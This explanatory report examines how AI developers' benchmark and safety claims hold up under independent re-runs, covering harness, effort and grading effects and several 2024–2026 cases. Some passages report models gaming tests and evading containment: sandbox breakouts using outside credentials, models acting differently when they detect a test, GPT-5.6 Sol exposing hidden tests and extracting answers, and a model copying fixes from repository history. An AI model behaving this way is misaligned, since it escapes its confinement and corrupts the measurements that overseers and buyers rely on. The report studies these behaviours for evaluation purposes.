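# Checking AI developers' capability and safety claims against independent testing

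## What do AI developers claim at launch, and what does checking a claim involve?

An AI developer is a company that trains large AI models and sells access to them. When it releases a new model, it also publishes test results, usually after running most of the tests itself. It publishes them in a launch report, which is a web page with a table of scores for customers and the press, and in a system card, which is a longer technical document covering the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Buyers choose between models partly on these results, and researchers and governments use them to judge how capable and dangerous the technology has become.

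Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. They think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". They add that public information rarely includes the exact conditions of a test, and that a reader cannot tell from it whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

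### One launch as an example

On 9 November 2026 the American developer Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to everyone. Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic reserves it mainly for organisations it has vetted. Anthropic's launch report, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), leads with two open problems solved in black hole physics and a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem put into computer-checkable form in 30 hours.

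Launch claims also include test scores. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup that warns readers to treat vendors' numbers as claims, gives several from Anthropic's table. Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a software engineering test, compared with 62.3% for Anthropic's earlier Opus 5.5. With tools allowed, Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions. The table also shows Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ahead of Fable 5.2 on AutomationBench, 53.9% to 51.4%.

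The table may still be selective even though it includes one defeat. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) examined 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025 and counted 231 different tests in the announcements. Of these tests, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The researchers conclude that developers choose tests to tell a story of progress, putting market positioning ahead of scientific comparison. They looked only at announcements, so the finding does not carry over to system cards.

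### Capability claims and safety claims

A capability claim is about what a model can do. For Mythos 5.2 the plainest one is in cybersecurity. The model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own test, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, managed 81.3%. (The same result can appear as a gain of 8.3 percentage points or of 10.2%, depending on whether one subtracts or divides.)

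A safety claim is about what a model cannot do ("does not reach the dangerous level") or will not do ("refuses 99% of harmful requests"). Anthropic made both kinds of claim for Mythos 5.2.

The claim of inability was Anthropic's judgement that the model had not crossed CB-2, the second of the company's thresholds for biological danger. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes some of the evidence from the system card. Participants, including a team of experts on viruses that infect bacteria, worked on research scenarios with the model's help. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what higher number would have changed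 it. In the vulnerability test the score is itself the claim, whereas this claim is a judgement based on the scores, so an outsider could reproduce every number and still disagree with it.

To test behaviour, Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment that a model is supposed to stay inside. The model could solve most of the tasks only by getting out. According to Help Net Security, it used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

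Unlike most coding scores, rates like these can be distorted by a model recognising a test and behaving differently because of it. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites a figure from the Mythos 5.2 card. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, a judging model concluded from internal readouts that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and had let this affect a real choice. The share for Opus 5.5 was 36%. Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changed the behaviour. If the model behaves better when it detects a test, its low rates of misconduct in the audit understate how often it would misbehave outside tests.

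### Which way to expect the error

A developer gains from a high capability score because customers and investors notice it. On tests of dangerous capabilities, a developer probably gains from a low score, because a model that crosses a threshold may need stricter safeguards or a later release. It may also reach fewer customers, as the restrictions on Mythos illustrate.

A checker should look for different mistakes in coding scores and bioweapons scores. A coding score is more likely to be too high, and the usual causes to check for are contamination (test questions or answers in the model's training data) and a setup that someone tuned to the test. A bioweapons score is more likely to be too low, and the first cause to check for is poor elicitation. Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model to show its full ability, such as giving it good instructions, suitable tools and several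 attempts. A capable model may get a low score if a tester gives it only a bare question and one try, and on a dangerous task a low score makes the model look safe. Refusal rates are more likely to be too high, because a high rate makes the model look safe.

Some figures bear on both capability and safety. The 89.6% on known vulnerabilities is a selling point for companies that want to find bugs in their own code, but it also measures how useful the model could be to an attacker. Anthropic also says that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing while its safeguards stayed as robust. Customers will care about the drop in blocked requests, which is easier to confirm than the robustness of the safeguards. But a check of the drop alone could mistake weaker safeguards for more accurate ones.

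None of this is evidence that a particular number is wrong. Mowshowitz accepted the CB-2 decision but rejected another in the same card. He thinks Anthropic should have declared a threshold for autonomy crossed, and he cites an estimate by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

### A score belongs to a model, a setup and a test

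A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. GPQA Diamond is a simple example, with 198 graduate-level science questions that each have four possible answers. Its small size makes it easy to reason about, although Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of models, now lists it under legacy evaluations in its published method, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

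There is no single way to run the GPQA Diamond benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks itself, compared four public implementations and found that the prompt wording differed. The default temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, ranged from 0 to 1.

Prompt wording matters little for current models on a test this simple. On long tasks, much more depends on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and memory between steps during a test. Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness shifted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

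Scores also depend on reasoning effort, a setting for how much computation a model uses before it answers. Fable 5.2 topped Artificial Analysis's combined index at 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That lead depends on the highest setting, "max". One step down, at "xhigh", the model is in a tie at 62, as Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. If both reports refer to the same edition of the index, lowering the effort by one step removes the entire lead. More effort does not always raise scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 first said that Fable 5 had done best on a benchmark called Vending-Bench at "max", but two days after publication the company corrected the setting to "high". Anyone who had tried to repeat the result from the first version would have used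 the wrong setting.

That leaves the model, which can be hard to identify from its name alone. During training, a developer saves many versions, called checkpoints, and may test several before releasing one. After release, the served model is the one that answers when a user uses the product or its programming interface (API). With Fable 5.2, this is sometimes a different model. When the safeguards block a request, Anthropic passes it to the older Opus 4.8 if the subject is cybersecurity, or to Opus 5 if it is biology.

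Such substitutions affect scores. In Anthropic's figures for the June models, reported by R&D World (2026), Mythos 5 scored 88.0 and Fable 5 scored 84.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line. The two share the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), but Fable scored lower because its safeguards passed some tasks to Opus 4.8 partway through. For the next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the gap on Terminal-Bench was 5.1 points, and the blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, stresses that the lost tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. To check a score, a tester therefore needs to know the checkpoint, safeguards, harness, effort setting and benchmark version used to produce it.

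### Four ways to check a claim

An independent test is one that a body outside the developer's control designs or runs. For Mythos 5.2, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), METR and a third organisation, Frontier Design, tested the underlying model before release. Outsiders can also check a claim without testing anything new. The main options are these:

- Re-run the same benchmark on the same model. A re-run can reveal a mistake, or a favourable setup that the developer did not describe.
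- Use fresh questions, ideally from a held-out test set, which its owner keeps private so that no model can have trained on it. A marked drop from the old questions to equally hard new ones points to contamination.
- Confirm the model's identity. This shows whether the checkpoint behind the published score is also the model that customers reach.
- Review the developer's own evidence without running new tests, which is called a methodology review. It can expose weak elicitation, or a conclusion that goes beyond the data.

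Each kind of check can catch problems that another misses. A model that has memorised a test's answers will do just as well when the test is re-run, so a successful re-run doesn't rule out contamination. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 corrects a statement about ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Anthropic had written that it trained only on the public training puzzles, but the training data also included the public test puzzles. Re-running the public test would not have revealed this. Anthropic also replaced a chart of scores on the public test set with scores from a semi-private set, on which it had not trained.

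Fresh questions are of little use if the wrong model answers them. Several organisations that tried to evaluate Fable 5 found that it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI, reports that even professional testers could not easily tell which model was answering.

### How much of a score is luck

Before anyone reads meaning into a gap between two scores, they need to know how large a gap chance alone would produce. Suppose a model gets 85% on GPQA Diamond. With another 198 questions of the same kind it might have got 83% or 88%. The standard error (SE) measures this spread. Count each answer as 1 or 0. If a share *p* of the answers is right, the variance of a single answer is *p*(1 − *p*), and averaging over *n* independent answers divides the variance by *n*. The standard error is the square root of the result:

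$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With *p* = 0.85 and *n* = 198, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points. Scores fall within two standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time, so a score of 85% is compatible with a true value from 80% to 90%.

The same formula can be applied to Anthropic's figures. A score of 89.6% on 1,829 vulnerabilities has a standard error of 0.7 points, so chance does not explain the 8.3-point lead over Opus 5.5. In the sandbox test, the standard error is about 0.4 points. The fall from 21% for Mythos 5.1 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 is far too big to be chance, but Opus 5.5 had a rate of 3.3%, and a difference of 0.2 points is about four scenarios in 1,800. This evidence does not show whether Mythos 5.2 or Opus 5.5 is better behaved. The formula also covers only chance, so a badly contaminated benchmark can still have a very small standard error.

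The 2.5 points on GPQA Diamond combine two kinds of noise. Question noise comes from which questions happened to be included in the benchmark. Run noise comes from the model choosing its words partly at random, so it may get a question right in one run and wrong in the next. Two runs on the same 198 questions have the same question noise, so any chance difference between their scores comes from run noise.

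For example, a hypothetical model might always get 150 of the 198 questions right, always get 12 wrong, and get each of the other 36 right half the time. Its average score would be 168, or 85%. Only its results on those 36 questions would vary between runs. Their variance is 36 × 0.25 = 9, so the standard deviation is 3 questions, or 1.5 points. Question noise accounts for the rest of the 2.5 points. It is about 2 points, because the squares add up (1.5² + 2² = 2.5²).

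Suppose the developer reports 85% for this model and an outsider gets 80%. The standard error of the gap between two runs on the same questions is 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points, so a 5-point gap is more than twice what chance would typically produce and deserves an explanation. Someone who applied the textbook formula to each score separately, as if each run had drawn its own questions, would get 3.6 points and dismiss the gap as chance. The 3.6 figure would be right if the outsider had used new questions, since a new set adds its own noise. A 5-point drop on 198 new questions is therefore weak evidence of contamination.

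Real models may differ from the invented one. If a model had an 85% chance of answering each question correctly, run noise would account for the full 2.5 points, and only repeated runs can show how large the run noise is for a given model. When Epoch AI ran OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and scores varied about as much even when the implementation stayed the same. Testers therefore usually run the benchmark 8 to 32 times and average the results. Averaging 16 runs cuts run noise to a quarter, from 1.5 points to 0.4 for the invented model, but doesn't change the question noise. If the developer and the outside tester both average 16 runs on the same questions, luck is unlikely to explain a gap of much more than one point.

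## Do independent re-runs reproduce the published scores?

Independent re-runs mostly reproduce the published scores on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI compared the published scores of eight models with scores from its own runs. It chose one model from each developer, the best performer among those it had tested that were released between 2023 and 2025. Seven of the published scores are the developers' own. Mistral had not published a GPQA result for Mistral Large, so Epoch used an outside tester's figure that Mistral had endorsed.

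| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Gap (points) | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
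| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Every gap between the published and re-run scores is smaller than three points. Epoch found no significant difference for any of the eight models and concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. It also saw no evidence that developers had asked a model each question many times and submitted the most common answer, which can inflate the score.

### How small an exaggeration could Epoch have noticed?

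Epoch used a z-test, which divides the gap between two scores by the standard error:

$$z = \frac{\text{published score} - \text{Epoch's score}}{\text{SE}}$$

A gap counts as significant if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which would happen by chance only 5% of the time. For GPT-5, *z* is 1.2 / 2.2, or 0.55. Llama 4 Maverick has the highest value, 1.0, and Meta could have published any score up to about 72.4% without the gap being significant. Depending on the model, a gap had to reach between 3.9 and 6.3 points to be significant. Epoch's comparison is therefore good evidence against large exaggerations on this benchmark, but it provides very little evidence about small ones.

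The threshold is this high because Epoch's standard error includes question noise, even though both sides used the same questions. A test that counted only run noise could detect smaller gaps and might well have flagged some of these, since four of the developers' scores are between 1.2 and 2.8 points above Epoch's. But that test would need the number of runs behind each developer's score, which Epoch's data do not include.

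Pooling the models can also help reveal a small bias. Without Mistral Large, six of the seven published scores are higher than Epoch's, and the average gap is 1.1 points in the developers' favour. The six-to-one split is only weak evidence of bias. If there were no bias, each score would be as likely to land above Epoch's as below it, like a coin toss. Seven tosses have 2⁷ = 128 equally likely outcomes, of which 8 contain at least six heads and another 8 contain at least six tails. The chance of a split at least this lopsided in either direction is therefore 16/128, or 12.5%.

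This calculation is called a sign test, and with seven models it can reach the usual 5% level only if all seven scores fall on the same side. Six do, and DeepSeek R1's falls on the other side by 0.2 points. If DeepSeek had published 71.8% instead of 71.5%, the probability would have dropped from 12.5% to 1.6%, so the result is too sensitive to one model's score to settle the question.

Unlike the sign test, a t-test accounts for the size of the gaps, and it gives a stronger result. The average gap is three times its standard error of 0.38 points, which would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. Seven numbers are few for a t-test too, but a real offset of about one point seems plausible. Developers may have picked a favourable prompt or a lucky run, or Epoch's standard setup may lower most models' scores by a point. Epoch warns that its comparison would not detect a bias in its own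 method. Either way, the offset is small, since one point on GPQA Diamond is only two questions.

A bigger limitation is that Epoch compared one model per developer on one benchmark. GPQA Diamond is public and cheap to run, so outsiders would probably catch a developer who exaggerated by much, and that isn't true of every test. (The better-known dispute about Llama 4 Maverick, over its rank on the public leaderboard LMArena, was about which version Meta had entered.)

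### Reflection 70B: a re-run that failed

Independent results on short tests can also fall far short of a developer's claims, as they did in September 2024. Matt Shumer, chief executive of the startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, a modified version of Meta's Llama 3.1, as "the world's top open-source model". Almost immediately, Artificial Analysis ran MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, on the weights Shumer had published. VentureBeat (2024) reported that Reflection scored the same as the older Llama 3 70B and well below Llama 3.1 70B, the model it was supposed to improve on.

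Shumer said something had gone wrong when the weights were uploaded. Artificial Analysis then got access to a private API and saw much better results, though still below the original claims. It could not verify which model the API was running. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, admitted he had been unable to reproduce the scores he had given Shumer.

Nearly a month later, Chaudhary reported a bug in his evaluation code. A VentureBeat follow-up (2024) lists the old and new scores. The score fell from 79.7% to 70.8% on MATH, which contains competition problems, and from 99.2% to 95.2% on GSM8K, which contains school-level problems. Two other scores fell by two or three points, while MMLU and GPQA rose slightly. Chaudhary produced the corrected scores himself, but he also published the weights, data and code so that others could repeat the tests.

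Yuchen Jin of Hyperbolic Labs, who had helped to host the model, did not accept the explanation, pointing out that Chaudhary claimed to have reproduced all but two of the scores when at least four had changed. Other critics suspected that the private API had passed questions on to Anthropic's Claude, which Chaudhary denied.

Whatever the cause, outsiders found the discrepancy within days because they could download the model. The private API was much less useful, because a good score there could not show that the published model was good.

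### Much larger gaps when the model uses tools

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 software repair tasks. In each task, a model gets a code repository and a description of a fault, investigates, and edits the code. The repair counts if the edited code passes a set of tests. Such a task can be set up in many more ways than a multiple-choice question can.

OpenAI reported that its o1 model solved 48.9% of the 500 tasks. It solved only about 30% when the researcher Alejandro Cuadron tested it, according to The Decoder. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance does not explain the 19-point gap. OpenAI used the Agentless harness, which gives a model very specific instructions, while Cuadron used OpenHands, which leaves it more freedom in how to approach a problem. Cuadron suspected that Agentless favours models that have memorised solutions. His result is consistent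 with that, but also with o1 being bad at planning its own work.

Both scores can be correct. OpenAI's figure was for o1 running in Agentless, so a customer who relied on it when planning to use the model in OpenHands would have expected far too much.

That case is now old, and the benchmark itself is largely outdated. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls it increasingly contaminated and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. But gaps also appeared with later models. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a blog post that relays a thread by Epoch, gives GPT-5.1 a score of 68% in Epoch's run and 76.3% in OpenAI's. Epoch leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its machines, but this does not explain the gap, since Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* estimates that dropping them changes a typical score by about 0.1 points.

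The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, provides a cleaner comparison because it ran both kinds of test on the same models. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on rented hardware, using DeepSeek's recommended settings. To check its setup, it re-ran GPQA Diamond and reproduced DeepSeek's published result, scoring 90%. On SWE-bench Verified it got 74%, whereas LLM Stats' *SWE-Bench Verified*, a page on a site that collects benchmark scores, lists the model at 80.6%.

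CAISI also ran Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 91% on GPQA Diamond and 79% on SWE-bench Verified. The published figures, as compiled by Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, are 91.3% and 80.8%. The re-runs of SWE-bench Verified compare as follows:

| Model | Published score (%) | Re-run (%) | Gap (points) | Who re-ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 48.9 | about 30 | about 19 | Cuadron, via The Decoder |
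| GPT-5.1 | 76.3 | 68 | 8.3 | Epoch AI, via gu-log |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.6 | 74 | 6.6 | CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8 | 79 | 1.8 | CAISI |

If CAISI's setup had taken the same number of points off both models, buyers could still have used the published scores to rank them. It didn't. The published scores put Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in a virtual tie, 0.2 points apart, whereas in CAISI's run Opus leads by five points. (That lead is a little under two standard errors by the textbook formula, so it is suggestive at best.)

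### A lower re-run may be the outsider's fault

All four re-runs came out below the published score. This doesn't by itself show exaggeration, because an outsider's harness can also lower a model's score. CAISI says that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', and thinks the likely reasons are its instructions, its harness and its limits on tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). In February 2026 Epoch made a major upgrade to its own setup and re-tested important models, and the same models scored significantly higher.

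Princeton University's *HAL*, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, tested Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench first with its own harness and later with Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. The second score was so much higher, especially after the team corrected some grading errors by hand, that the team declared the benchmark solved. The first independent score had badly understated the model's ability.

A lower score in an independent re-run shows that the score depends on the test setup, but it takes more work to find out whether the developer's setup was unusually generous or the independent tester's was poor.

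A re-run can confirm a published score without confirming the developer's broader claim about capability, because it covers only the benchmarks the developer reported. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score but disagreed with the broader claim. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. On CAISI's wider set of tests, it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to that set in advance, so it could not pick tests by their results.

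### Most published scores have nothing to compare them with

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models into one database. In it, 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had scores from only one party. The database is incomplete, but the share is so high that scores from a second party are clearly the exception.

Re-running a test properly also requires its settings. The database has 213 results for GPT-5, and 202 of them lack the temperature or the token limit. An outsider can run the test with guessed values, but if the score then differs from the published one, nobody can tell whether the guesses caused the difference. In 180 cases, a developer and an outsider had both published a score for the same model and benchmark. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' entries contained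 only 16.6% of them on average.

The same model can get different scores even on a short question-and-answer test. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, range from 84.7% on LLM Stats to 98.9% at Artificial Analysis. Reuel and colleagues think different setups are the likely cause.

In about half of the cases where several organisations could be compared on the same measure (94 of 181), their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold. That figure is unreliable. In a check of the software that matches benchmark names across sources, only 77.4% of the matches were right, so some of the disagreements may be between different tests. The threshold also makes no allowance for chance. And because the comparisons include disagreements between outside organisations, the figure is not the rate at which developers' claims fail.

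Outsiders can most easily re-run open-weight models, which anyone can download, but buyers see little independent evidence even for these models at launch. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models from 2020 to 2026 and found that only 8 included any third-party evaluation. In 22 of the 40, some or all of the scores for rival models came from other reports, while 8 developers re-ran the rival models under a single setup. Copying scores saves money, but it spreads any mistake in the original score to every later table that uses it. Language models classified the reports for this study and no human has checked the results, so the counts are approximate. They also exclude any tests that outsiders ran after a report appeared.

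For closed models, Amin observes that most frontier scores come from the developers and that independent checks follow weeks to months later. Some current projects run every model with one common harness instead of trying to reproduce the developer's number. The SWE-bench team did this for a batch of new models in February 2026, and Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed the results as a rare set that the labs had not reported themselves. The team says on the SWE-bench site that it does not tune this harness for higher scores. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the Center for AI Safety takes the same approach to that harder benchmark. A common harness compares models fairly under equal conditions, but if a model scores lower there than in its launch report, the developer can always reply that its own harness is better.

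Such projects also struggle to keep up with new releases. HAL has paused adding new models. In autumn 2026 the software vendor Morph found no entry for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Fable 5.1 on the public part of Scale AI's standardised SWE-Bench Pro leaderboard.

The shortage matters most for tests in which a model acts through tools. In the database of Reuel and colleagues, 15.1% of the results on these benchmarks come from the developer alone, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks, and no entry for a tool-based test records the run's plan and limits. A buyer can reasonably trust a large developer's GPQA Diamond score to within about three points. A score on software tasks is that reliable only in the harness the developer used, and it can easily differ by six to eight points in others.

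## How can two careful tests of one model give different scores?

A benchmark fixes the tasks and the scoring rule, but the tester still has to write a prompt, pick a harness, set the reasoning effort, decide how many attempts count and set up the grading. Two testers can make different choices without either making a mistake, and the effect on the score ranges from almost nothing to more than 30 points.

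### Prompt, harness and effort

Prompt wording has the smallest effect, at least on a simple test. Epoch AI compared implementations of GPQA Diamond. Some ask the model to think step by step, one only tells it how to format its answer, and some add that it is a helpful assistant. Scores for gpt-oss ranged from 74% to 80% across these implementations, but with only 198 questions the difference was not statistically significant.

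Prompts can matter more on long tasks. When OpenAI ran its model GPT-6 Astra on the coding benchmark FrontierCode, it added instructions to avoid unnecessary test files and follow the project's conventions. According to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, these resemble the instructions in the company's coding product, Codex, and nobody optimised them for the test. But the page gives no score without them. Astra scored 64.5% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9%, so even a small effect could change how the two compare.

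The harness usually has a larger effect because it supplies the model's tools as well as its prompts. In Epoch AI's comparison on SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness shifted scores by up to 15 points. Epoch AI also finds that weaker models are the most sensitive to the harness.

The programming interface through which the harness calls the model can matter too. Many testers use a format called Chat Completions, because nearly every company supports it. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses API. The developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 points between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, where the model deals with a simulated user. Both figures come from the developers themselves. (With open-weight models, the choice of hosting company can matter even more.)

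Running a model at a higher reasoning level can double its score. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, models write exploits (working attacks) for recently discovered software vulnerabilities. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the company's launch page first gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, 5.5% on this test and later 11.5%. OpenAI told her that the higher score came from a reasoning level that Sol's customers cannot buy.

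The same launch page shows the highest score a model got at any effort level, which depends partly on luck. Suppose a model does equally well at all six effort levels, and its scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the tester runs it once at each level, the highest score will be on average about 1.9 points (1.27 standard deviations) above the true score. A competitor's score isn't inflated in this way if the tester ran it at only one level.

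### How many attempts count

If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails all *k* of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model solves a task 40% of the time and gets three attempts, it passes 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³) when one correct attempt is enough, and 35% of the time (3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³) when at least two must be correct. If the tester averages the three attempts, the expected score is 40%.

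This formula works for a single task but not for a whole benchmark, since some tasks are much harder than others. On SRE-Bench, where a model has to work out what a program does without seeing its source code, OpenAI published results for both one attempt and four. Astra's score rose from 88.0% to 99.2%, and Sol's from 55.9% to 68.7%. If every task had been equally hard for Sol, its four-attempt score would have been 96%. Instead, Sol failed nearly a third of the tasks on all four attempts, and it would probably have failed most of those on a fifth. So a reader can't calculate the four-attempt score from the one-attempt score alone.

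Counting the best of several attempts is reasonable when the user can easily tell success from failure. An attacker can see whether an exploit worked and try again if it didn't, so the four-attempt score is the better measure of the danger. The one-attempt score is more useful to a customer who asks a legal question four times and gets four different answers, because they may not know which one is right.

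### Missing tasks, faulty environments and graders

Testers sometimes leave tasks out. OpenAI ran its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of infrastructure problems. Suppose a model solves 70% of the 477, which is 334 tasks. Its score on all 500 would be 66.8% if it failed every missing task and 71.4% if it solved every one. Neither extreme is likely, and Epoch also leaves out 16 tasks with almost no effect. But the missing tasks could account for a two-point gap between models.

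A faulty test environment can distort scores even more. IQuest-Coder, a model with 40 billion parameters, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. Then a developer known as Xeophon noticed that the test environment apparently contained each project's complete version history, including changes made after the bug the model was supposed to fix. The model had looked up the existing fixes instead of writing its own, as The Decoder reported in *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. A tester who removed the later history would get a lower score from the same model. Faults in the environment can also lower scores by making a task impossible. A model with web access may find the benchmark's answers online.

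Finally, testers choose a grader. On GPQA Diamond, a short piece of code extracts the letter the model chose. It can miss a correct answer in an unexpected format, but testers can fix that. Open-ended answers usually need a second language model as judge, and Epoch AI warns that the choice of judge can change scores considerably. On HealthBench Professional, a healthcare test, OpenAI used its own GPT-5.4 to grade Anthropic's models. Developers also disagree about the rules. On OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test, OpenAI used the official settings for Claude's scores, whereas Anthropic had modified some tasks and their grading for its own system card.

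### Eleven hours or 270 hours for the same model

Grading decisions had a very large effect when METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on software tasks. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time.

Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested in the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how one scores such attempts:

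| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Left out of the data | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| As success | over 270 | none given |

Every row has a flaw. Scoring the cheating as failure could understate Sol's ability, because Sol may have been able to solve some of the tasks honestly. Scoring it as success credits Sol with a different skill from the one the task was supposed to measure, and puts the estimate far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and it biases the result upwards if Sol cheated mainly where it would otherwise have failed.

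METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so its independent assessment relied partly on the developer's own numbers. METR also thinks that how prompts and task instructions are worded can affect how often a model cheats, so a tester with a different harness might have seen less cheating.

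### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Humans can solve every game, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with humans. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that makes the test, ran GPT-6 Astra at six effort levels in each of two harnesses. It published all twelve results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* on 3 September 2026, the day the model launched.

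The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. Between requests, a model keeps only the notes it has written. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the developer designed for its own model. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. When a conversation grows too long, it also condenses the earlier part, which OpenAI calls compaction.

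| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard (%) | Score, Provider Adapter (%) | Cost, Standard ($ thousand) | Cost, Provider Adapter ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 | 49.8 | 23.5 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26.1 | 17.3 |

Astra's best score rose from 62.7% in the Standard harness to 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, and the better run cost 28% less. Even with reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best Standard result. A model with reasoning off should have little hidden reasoning to preserve, so the gain at that setting presumably comes mostly from how the adapter handles long conversations.

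Reasoning effort affects scores a great deal in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter, where every score is within about three points of the best. The Standard scores don't rise steadily with effort, though. Astra scored twice as high with reasoning off as at low effort. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so it is hard to know how much of that difference is random variation between runs. Such variation could also explain why "high" beat "max" in the Provider Adapter, but it can't plausibly explain the gap between the harnesses, which is at least 36 points at every level.

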